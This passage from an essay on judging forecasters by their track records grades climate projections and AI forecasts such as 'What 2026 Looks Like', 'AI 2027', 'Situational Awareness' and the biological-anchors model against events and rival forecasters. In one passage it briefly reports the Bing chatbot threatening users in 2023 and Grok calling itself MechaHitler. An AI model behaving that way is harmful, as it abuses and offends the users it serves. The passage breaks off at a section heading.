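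Hausfather and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 and found that ten were consistent with the warming that followed. They then compared how much warming each model had predicted for a given change in forcing, the net effect of greenhouse gases and other influences on the Earth's energy balance. By this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations, and James Hansen's well-known 1988 projection did much better. Its middle scenario had predicted about 50 percent too much warming, largely because it assumed more methane and more CFCs (refrigerant gases) than people released.

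Hausfather and colleagues had better grounds for their correction than Tetlock's experts usually had for their excuses, although both involve arguing that the forecast would have been right if something else had happened. Scientists can estimate the forcing from measurements of gases, volcanic dust and sunlight, without first looking at how well the models did. Hausfather and colleagues also applied the same correction to every projection, including the ones that already looked right.

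Correcting a forecast for the actual inputs can count against a model as well as in its favor. Suppose a model predicts 0.3 degrees of warming per decade on the assumption that the forcing will rise by 0.6 units. If the forcing rises by only 0.4, the corrected prediction is 0.2 degrees. Observed warming of 0.2 degrees then counts as a success for the model, although the published forecast was wrong. Observed warming of 0.3 degrees counts as a miss, because the published forecast was right only by accident. Someone who checks the inputs only after a failed forecast will overlook these accidental successes.

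We should also correct an input only if the forecaster did not claim to predict it. Hansen published three scenarios because he did not know how much greenhouse gas people would emit. If an investor predicts that a company's shares will rise because it will win a contract, the contract is part of the forecast, and the investor cannot later treat it as an outside input. Models of AI progress that take the price of computing as an input, such as the "biological anchors" forecast, raise the same issue.

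Which result to use depends on the new question. If we want to know how much the Earth will warm for a given rise in greenhouse gases, the relevant record is the corrected one, 14 out of 17. If we want to know how warm it will be in 2050, someone also has to predict emissions, so the uncorrected record, 10 out of 17, is a better guide.

### Short-range and long-range skill

A method can also fail when the new problem is a larger version of the old one, as Muehlhauser (2016) found in the early history of AI. Some researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed that if they understood how to play great chess, they would understand the core of human intelligence. Their programs did well on what the historian Daniel Crevier called "carefully simplified problems in restricted areas," but the techniques were of little use elsewhere. I. J. Good, who later defended the Titius–Bode rule, guessed in 1962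 that machines would take over the most difficult problems in science by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994.

Forecasting further ahead can have a similar effect, because small errors compound. Suppose a quantity grows by 50 percent a year and a forecaster expects 40 percent. After one year her forecast is about 7 percent too low, which most graders would call a near miss. After ten years it is too low by half. Someone reading her short-range record would not expect an error that large unless they noticed that all her errors were in the same direction.

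We have little direct evidence about whether people who are good at short-range questions are also good at long-range ones, because the tournaments that identified superforecasters began only in the early 2010s and most of their questions closed within a year or so. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, explains why the skills may differ. People who answer many short questions get quick feedback, which teaches them, among other things, that events usually move more slowly than the news suggests. That lesson is useful for questions about next month but may mislead them on questions about the next 20 years. He also notes that two groups of forecasters with good short-range records reached different conclusions about AI. His own group, Samotsvety, expected more transformative change than the forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute had chosen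 for a survey on existential risk, and we can't tell from their short-range records which group to believe.

In his early research, Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) covers things that seldom change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where borders lie. Sempere reports that experts' forecasts for 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, which he considers not terrible. But a low score is easy to get when changes are rare. If 7.6 percent of the cases changed, someone who gave every case a 7.6 percent chance of changing would also score 0.07.

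The same study does suggest that short-range results can help, because a forecaster who cannot beat a baseline over one year is a poor choice for a 20-year forecast. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in borders, and accuracy fell faster over time on subjects where expertise had given no advantage even at short range.

The baseline can look better than it is. Sempere imagines a world with a 2 percent chance of a great catastrophe each year. On average, 50 years will pass before one occurs, and until then a forecaster who says 2 percent will have a slightly worse record than one who says almost zero. After 49 years without a catastrophe, the Bayes factor favours a forecaster who says 0.1 percent over one who says 2 percent by about 2.6. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, that year alone favours the 2 percent forecaster by a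 factor of 20, and the whole record then favours her by a factor of nearly 8.

Even then, the Brier score would hardly show the difference. Over the 50 years, the forecaster who said 2 percent would average 0.0196, and one who said a catastrophe was impossible would average 0.0200. The averages are so close because the score weights every year equally, though nearly all the useful evidence is in one of them.

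"No change" and "the trend continues" are good baselines in most years because most years are alike. Neither predicts when a break will come, so their good scores in quiet years are little help in judging a forecast of a break.

### A formula for carrying a record over

We can combine these considerations in a simple formula:

chance of success = r·t·a + (1 − r·t)·b

We estimate r, the probability that the forecaster has real insight, by comparing the record with rival explanations. If the insight exists, t is the probability that it carries over to the new question. If it does carry over, the forecaster's predictions come true at rate a. Otherwise they do no better than a baseline forecast, which succeeds at rate b.

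We found earlier that six independent near misses, compared with a trend line, give r = 0.88. If t = 0.5, a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, then r·t is 0.44 and the chance of success is 0.44 × 0.7 + 0.56 × 0.2, or 0.42. Before we saw the record, when r was 0.5, the chance would have been about 0.33, so even this impressive record raises it by less than 10 percentage points.

More evidence of the same kind would not raise them much further. If the record made us certain that the forecaster had insight, r would be 1 and the chance of success would be 0.45. If r stayed at 0.88 but we were certain that the insight carried over, the chance would be 0.64. For Le Verrier in 1859, r was already close to 1, and almost all the doubt was about t, the probability that his insight carried over.

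Modest doubts about whether old assumptions still hold can lower t to about 0.5. Suppose the new forecast relies on three assumptions that worked before, and each has an 80 percent chance of holding in the new situation. If these chances are independent, all three will hold about 51 percent of the time. The value should be higher if the forecaster has already moved successfully from one kind of question to another, or if the new forecast uses only the assumptions that produced the old successes.

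The formula is too generous in assuming that a forecaster whose insight fails to carry over will still do as well as the baseline. People who trust a method beyond its range may do worse than people who have no method. Le Verrier, for example, would have come closer to Neptune's real orbit if he had started from a shorter distance than the Titius–Bode rule gave. If forecasters whose insight does not carry over succeed only 5 percent of the time, the result in our example falls from 0.42 to about 0.35.

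The best way to estimate t is to test the forecaster on a smaller question of the new kind that will be settled soon. Suppose her rates of success are the same as before. If she gets the question right, the probability that she has insight which carries over rises from 0.44 to 0.73, and the chance that her next prediction of this kind succeeds rises from 0.42 to 0.57. If she gets it wrong, the chance that her next prediction succeeds falls to about 0.31. One result of the new kind can matter more than any number of further successes of the old kind, which could not raise the chance above 0.45.

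## AI forecasts graded against events alone

Several people have checked well-known AI forecasts line by line against what happened. They did not measure how well rival forecasters did on the same questions, so their grades show how often the predictions came close but not how hard it was to come close.

### Thirty-five predictions from 2021

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer (2025) picked out every statement he could treat as a meaningful prediction from the parts of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay that cover 2022 to 2024. Some contained numbers, such as the size of the largest models, while others were as loose as "The hype is building." He graded them for correctness (0 to 2) and difficulty (1 to 5) using Arb's scheme, in about an hour and mostly by intuition.

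The totals in Spicer's table do not match its rows. He reports 8 predictions as partly right and 6 as wrong, but the rows add up to 9 and 7:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Mean correctness (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

Spicer gives the overall mean as 1.43, slightly higher than these counts allow. Either way, more than half of the predictions were fully correct. Kokotajlo scores 54 percent if the partly right predictions count for nothing and 80 percent if they count in full.

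The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024. Spicer thought the drop was unsurprising, particularly because Kokotajlo had aimed for a broadly correct story and had not meant each statement to be graded as a prediction. The last single-year row, rather than the total, shows how well Kokotajlo does three years ahead.

Graders also disagree about individual predictions. One example is the essay's prediction that no substantially bigger models would appear in 2024. Spicer lists it among the most impressive successes. Collier described it to Kokotajlo as a miss, because companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo did not dispute this.

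Another prediction was that by 2024 the largest training run would have used about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Spicer first compared this with a model trained with 3.5 × 10²⁴, which made the prediction about 14 times too high. A commenter pointed out that training xAI's Grok-2 had taken about 3 × 10²⁵, which put the prediction within a factor of two.

Spicer changed several grades after showing them to Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. The changes may all have been improvements, but a colleague of the forecaster is more likely to notice grades that are too harsh than ones that are too generous.

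Nobody could find much support for the prediction that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 because of "lots of new fabs" (chip factories). Spicer found that seven fabs had opened since 2022. Only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced kind.

Kokotajlo reviewed the whole essay with Collier in early 2026, including the last two years, which Spicer had left out. He admitted the misses described earlier, on propaganda, chip factories and training on games, and explained some of them. For example, he had expected AI assistants to play video games with their users, but had not considered how little a company would earn from this or how expensive it is for a model to process video. He said he should have done more "napkin math" about the business side. He had also expected political groups to split off onto separate internets, each with its own AI.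 He now thinks this prediction failed partly because technology companies became less openly left-wing, so conservatives had less reason to leave.

Kokotajlo's essay predicted that users would grow dissatisfied with chatbots' standard denials of having feelings and would look for other answers. Something like this happened, and people's posts about it then entered the data used to train later chatbots. Kokotajlo said he had not foreseen that the posts would become training data and shouldn't get the same credit for that.

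### "AI 2027" after nine months

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, and its authors promised to make it concrete enough to grade. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the part set in 2025. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

In the scenario, for example, the leading AI company's market value reaches $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April and reached $500 billion in October. The prediction was only four months early, but the rise took six months instead of about two, so the actual pace was roughly one third of the predicted pace.

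Other results varied widely:

- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was supposed to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- The scenario gives the leading company a lead of three to nine months. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the actual lead among American companies at zero to two.

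AI software R&D uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research on AI software, was much further behind, at 17 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, partly because a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was close to their original assumption for the start of the scenario. This miss was more serious than the one on the company's market value because uplift drives the scenario's acceleration in 2027.

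Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, but the figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. They first combined the predictions within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then averaged the categories, which gave between 58 and 66 percent. Without this grouping, the mean of the 15 predictions would have been 75 percent and the median 84 percent.

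The direct average is higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged 95 percent, for example, the other eight must have averaged about 58 percent to give a mean of 75. Lifland and Kokotajlo had a good reason for preferring the category average, the less flattering number. They were fairly sure how much computing power companies would have and much less sure what AI would be able to do with it.

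The result for one prediction also depended on which version of it they graded. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The horizon for 80 percent success was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model that matched the scenario's speed. But the graph they originally shared, which readers saw in 2025, mistakenly showed a faster curve, and the horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve.

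The predictions without numbers did better, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of them to be on pace. Some of this grading was generous. In the scenario, coding agents take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. The graders didn't think this had become especially common, but they gave credit because people were using agents more independently, which they took to be the spirit of the prediction.

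One passage describes a company writing principles for its AI and training the model to follow them. Companies were already doing this when the scenario came out, and Lifland and Kokotajlo called the prediction "an easy one." The prediction has a Bayes factor of 1 by the reasoning of earlier sections.

They were more careful in grading a prediction that no later incident would be as extreme as the Bing chatbot's threats to users in 2023. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself MechaHitler. A footnote in the scenario had excluded behaviour that users provoked, and Grok's was partly provoked, so they left the grade open. The exclusion predates the incident, which makes it a better defence than one invented afterwards, but it didn't settle the case.

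### Turning the misses into a new schedule

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the grades to correct the rest of the forecast. Their method is to write a detailed story, wait, and check whether events are roughly following it. If they are, Lifland and Kokotajlo measure how fast and move the remaining events earlier or later. We recommended this kind of correction for the forecaster whose developments all took 1.5 times as long as she predicted.

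The calculation takes the time from April 2025, when the scenario was published, to each later event and divides it by the pace. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year, 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, these events would come 32 and 51 months after publication.

| Pace | How Lifland and Kokotajlo got it | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
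|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category average | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | Their summary | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 75% | Mean of single predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average therefore moves the predicted arrival of superintelligence by about a year and a half. Lifland and Kokotajlo then adjusted the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly after 2025.

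The method uses a single number to describe progress on everything, but the 2025 results were very uneven. Revenue was ahead of schedule, while uplift had hardly moved. If the takeoff in 2027 depends mostly on uplift, the pace of uplift matters more than the average.

Rescheduling a scenario's later events by the measured pace also assumes that the pace will stay the same. Suppose a quantity in the scenario doubles after six months, again after four more and again after two more, but actually doubles every six months. After the first doubling, the pace is 100 percent. The third doubling comes at 18 months instead of 12, so the pace by then is 67 percent. A forecaster who measured the pace after the first doubling would have left the later dates unchanged, and they would have been too early. If the quantity instead sped up more than it does in the scenario, an early measurement would make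 the new dates too late.

Still, unlike many excuses, the method leads to predictions that can fail. If the 65 percent figure was right, the world in November 2026, 19 months after publication, should have looked like the scenario's description of about April 2026.

### Did the pace hold in 2026?

By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate to about 75 percent. If we take both estimates at face value, events had covered 0.65 × 9, or about 5.9 months of the scenario by the end of 2025, nine months after publication. By July, 15 months after publication, they had covered 0.75 × 15, or about 11.3 months. That is 5.4 months of the scenario in six months, or 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

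Part of that increase may come from a change in what they graded. In the summer, they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had included the slow result on SWE-bench. The new pace was 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures they counted and how they averaged them.

The scenario's political forecast for mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI companies into one project, but Nardo noted in December that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing with each other. Adjusting the scenario's pace would not make this forecast correct unless the merger happens later.

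A much larger surprise then came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result as Anthropic improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

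Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. They calculated that the original scenario had this speed-up arriving five months later, in April 2027 rather than November 2026. On that measure, 24 months of the scenario had taken 19 months, a pace of about 1.26 times the scenario's. A 65 percent pace would have put the world a year earlier in the scenario than April 2027, and a 75 percent pace ten months earlier.

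If METR's estimate is right, the rescheduled forecast failed its first important test, on the measure that was furthest behind in February and that matters most for the scenario's next predictions.

We should be cautious about the estimate itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Lorica reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when one includes models from other companies.

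The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but later gave further reasons for doubt. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power used for experiments. By one model of AI research, if computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would probably buy them more computing power for experiments.

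Tadepalli also distrusts employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said AI made them up to 12 times as fast. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models rather than go back to an older one, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies individual work about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast. He thinks the truth is somewhat higher.

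*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scenario with data on how people use AI at OpenAI and Google. Naam's figures imply that on September 1, AI at OpenAI could handle tasks of only about 12 minutes at 80 percent reliability. The scenario's curve is more than 100 times higher than his estimate for either company. We should expect some gap, because real work is messier than benchmark tasks. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. But a gap this large makes it hard to say that events are simply following the scenario.

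METR's public measurements fall in between. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had forecast that a typical run of their 2025 model at the scenario's speed would reach about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. That is 4.4 times as long, which would take about eight months at the current rate. The real gap is larger, because the 120-hour forecast is for tasks completed 80 percent of the time, not half. On the other hand, METR used new, harder tasks, and companies have stronger unreleased models.

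Exact comparisons of this kind are unreliable in any case. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. So we can be fairly confident that progress in 2026 was fast, but much less confident about which month of the scenario it corresponds to.

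### Dates that moved later, then earlier

Kokotajlo and colleagues did not rely on the 65 percent figure alone, and their forecasts shifted. Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion," the point at which AI rapidly improves itself, was 2027 when the project began in 2024. Astral Codex Ten reported that it was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast case. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

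Their dates moved further away during 2025, then came back:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, so the last row shows a larger jump than the dates suggest. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put Lifland's chance of even an automated coder before June 2027 at 10 percent. Less than three months later, Lifland thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive by the end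 of 2027.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists faster growth in METR's time horizons and the quality of a new Claude model, Opus 4.6, among the causes of the spring revisions. The model's quality persuaded Kokotajlo that an automated coder would need a time horizon of one year instead of three. The November change came mainly from METR's report on Anthropic.

Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, and these authors revised their forecasts in both directions, unlike the hedgehogs in Tetlock's study, who hardly changed their minds after a failure. But their August model had given such a large speed-up less than a 4 percent chance, which suggests that they were too confident then or overreacted in November.

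In November they reused that model after discarding every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These methods agree fairly well, but several start from the same report or from other data about Anthropic, so they would share any errors in those sources.

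The revisions also make this record harder to grade. Over two years, the authors published dates from 2027 to the early 2030s for related milestones, so whatever year a superhuman researcher arrives, one of their forecasts will have been close. A fair grader would choose the forecast in advance or weight each one by how long it stood. The authors' return to 2027 in November doesn't confirm the original scenario, because it is another forecast and only events can confirm the scenario.

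### A record cited in defence of a model

*AI 2027* came with a mathematical model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of it. One of the main complaints concerned a version of the model in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5 and the third about 4. The sum of this series is

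5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months,

however many doublings it includes. In this version, AI will be able to do tasks of any length within 50 months, and the length it could manage at the start makes little difference. A model that reaches nearly the same date from a time horizon of an hour or a millisecond is learning little from the data. titotal argued that the authors had not given good reasons to expect this kind of curve.

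In the discussion that followed, someone defended the model by citing the authors' forecasting record. Someone replied that this is a different kind of argument, which is correct, because the record could make the predicted date more credible without answering any of titotal's objections. Similarly, if a respected doctor makes an arithmetic error in a prescription, her reputation is still a reason to think she may have chosen the right drug, but it doesn't make the arithmetic right.

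As Lange's version of the coin example showed, a record should count for less once we can inspect the reasoning. titotal had examined the model and found specific faults. The 2021 essay was a story written without a model of this kind, so its successes are weak evidence of the authors' ability to build one. Pointing to the record would have been a good reply if titotal's objections had been vague, or if the authors had a history of building models that looked wrong and turned out right.

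The model gave December 2028 as its median date for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he suspected the model had undiscovered faults. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had made this adjustment. By November he and his colleagues expected an AI even more capable than a superhuman coder in 2027, which would make the model's date too late instead of too early. Even if the model's date proves accurate, titotal's criticism of its reasoning will still be right, because a badly justified model can produce a good date.

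### "Situational Awareness" and "biological anchors"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that called artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible." A scorecard two years later rated three of the essays' eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

Investment in AI grew even faster than Aschenbrenner had projected. He had also predicted that computing power and better algorithms would each add about half an order of magnitude a year, together multiplying "effective compute" by ten a year. Nathan Delisle's audit after one year found this roughly right, although individual models were up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend, which is a factor of three, or about six months of the predicted growth. Revenue fell short of Aschenbrenner's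 sketch of roughly $100 billion a year. Jamie Harris's evaluation in March 2026 put it at $60 billion at most.

The prediction graded as wrong was Aschenbrenner's claim that open models, which anyone can download, would fade. By mid-2026 the best open models were only three to six months behind the leading closed ones. That lead is too short to support the argument he used the prediction for, that the United States could keep a lasting advantage by locking up its companies' secrets. This weakens the defense that the prediction was nearly right because the very best models are still closed. According to the scorecard, a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the question. Stating this threshold avoids the problem of choosing a tolerance after seeing the result.

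The older "biological anchors" forecast failed in a different way. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using the human brain and evolution for comparison. She then estimated when someone could afford it, based on how much companies would spend, how fast hardware would get cheaper and how fast algorithms would improve. Her median date was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

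She was close on spending and hardware but far off on algorithms. She had assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that it had been halving about every eight months. Over five years, halving every 30 months makes training 4 times as efficient, while halving every eight months makes it about 180 times as efficient.

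The model multiplies her three inputs, so the one failure makes the combined result about 45 times too low, even though the other two inputs were near misses. If we graded the inputs separately, they might look like a fair record. A forecast that multiplies its inputs can be no more accurate than the worst of them unless their errors cancel.

Cotra, who now works at METR, has also graded a much newer forecast. In January 2026 she predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. But the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was too wide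 to show that a forecast of 24 was wrong. METR's November figure of 27 hours suggests that her January forecast may have been close, although the tasks are now harder.

### How risky the successes were

For the 2021 essay, Spicer multiplied each prediction's correctness grade by its difficulty grade and got an average of 3.37. Dividing this by the average correctness gives a figure he didn't calculate, the average difficulty of the predictions that earned credit, with fully correct ones counting double. That average is 2.4 with his figure for correctness and 2.5 with the corrected one, which is about halfway between expert consensus and speculation that follows a trend on Arb's scale. The same calculation for Isaac Asimov gives 3.0. Asimov was right much less often, but graders who knew how things had turned out rated his successes as harder.

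Every prediction that Spicer marked as wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo's record up to 2024 partly reflects getting the easier questions right. Some of his successes also relied on other people's work, such as Cotra's on the growth of models.

The prediction about the largest training run was riskier. When Kokotajlo wrote, the best-known language model was GPT-3, which had used about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the computation in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Extending that trend from GPT-3 to the end of 2024 would have given about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, hundreds of times too many. Even doubling every six months would have given 1.5 × 10²⁶, five times what Grok-2 used. Kokotajlo came within a factor of two because he expected growth to slow, which he could not have inferred from the trend alone.

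His predicted sequence, from chatbots to reasoning in writing to agents, is harder to assess. He called each step the obvious next one, but few people had written the steps down in order with dates. He says he was lucky with the exact years, and we should believe him, because a forecaster who had the right order but no idea of the timing would sometimes get the years right too.

The predictions in *AI 2027* for 2025 were less risky because they looked at most nine months ahead. The seven predictions about computing power were probably the safest, since companies plan data centres well over a year in advance. They are also the ones that raise the average. The revenue forecast was better evidence, because revenue was growing fast enough for a careless guess to miss by half.

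The scenario's riskiest prediction for 2026 was that AI would make AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. Few people would have expected this in April 2025 without a theory like the one behind the scenario. If METR's estimate holds up against the objections to it, this will be the first major success on the new kind of question, which concerns AI speeding up its own development. Most of the credit would belong to the scenario itself, because by August 2026 its authors no longer expected such a speedup so soon.

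## AI forecasts graded against rival forecasts

To judge how risky an AI forecast was, we need to know what other people expected at the time. A few projects have asked many forecasters the same questions, and we now know enough of the outcomes to compare the forecasters with each other and with simple rules.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest invited people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of the 421 participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

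About half of the survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research, and most of the median forecasts were close:

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Skill score against "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
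| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |

We calculated the skill scores from the medians. The baseline, a forecast of "no change", is easy to beat here, and the scores depend on the starting point. OpenAI's o3 model raised the record on SWE-bench Verified from 55 to 71.7 percent while people were still answering. The median's skill score is 0.23 measured from 71.7 percent, but it would be 0.73 measured from 55 percent.

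The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. The median forecast from people who answered before o3 came out was about 30 percent below the final result, and the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10 percent above it. The overall median was almost exactly right because it fell between the two.

The survey also includes rival forecasts for two of the predictions in *AI 2027*. Both forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, with *AI 2027* predicting 85 percent by mid-2025. *AI 2027* was much closer on revenue. It forecast $18 billion a year for OpenAI alone, while the survey's median forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined was $16 billion. The three companies' combined revenue reached $30.4 billion.

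Kokotajlo and colleagues had an advantage because they published in April 2025, while the survey gave its respondents an OpenAI figure from August 2024. But Epoch AI calculates that even a forecaster who had up-to-date figures and expected revenue to triple, the high end of what many respondents assumed, would have predicted $19.2 billion for the three companies. The revenue forecast in *AI 2027* therefore deserves credit.

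Respondents did worse on other questions about AI's effects. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are in several areas, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise. The ratings rose in all three areas that OpenAI kept rating, and the median forecasts had put the chances of a rise at 60, 30 and 65 percent. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as answering 50 percent every time. The median respondent also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6 percent did, up from about 0.45 percent, so a forecast of no change would have been nearly eight times closer.

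Some respondents gave ranges that they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer. The ranges contained it 81 percent of the time on the five benchmarks, but only 58 percent of the time on revenue.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later, but were no more accurate. The first group scored −0.014 on average and the second scored 0.059, with individual scores ranging from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 39 percent of the time.

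This result is little evidence of whose long-range view is right, because people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what high scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects human-level AI to take decades. If both predict the same score, reaching it has a Bayes factor of 1, so it favors neither view.

AI Digest opened another survey for 2026, but nobody can grade its year-end questions until the year is over.

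### Superforecasters and domain experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions (of 172) whose answers were known by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes.

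| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Bayes factor for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four factors gives about 65 in favour of the experts, but multiplying is valid only if the results were independent. All four depended on how quickly language models improved. If the surprising pace of that improvement explains all four results, the combined factor is closer to 3.

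In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict AI benchmark scores. They expected the best model to score about 13 percent on the MATH benchmark a year later, but it scored about 50 percent. His gradings of the forecasts in 2022 and 2023 were an early sign that good general forecasters underestimated AI.

The experts' higher expectations made their forecasts less accurate on climate technology. They predicted that clean hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Expecting fast technological progress improved forecasts about AI but worsened those about climate technology, and we could not have seen this difference by grading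 only the AI questions.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a forecast of either "no change" or "the trend continues." Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians only weakly beat "no change" and did not beat the trend.

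The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The rules would not necessarily do as well on questions about AI alone.

### A disagreement about the mathematics olympiad

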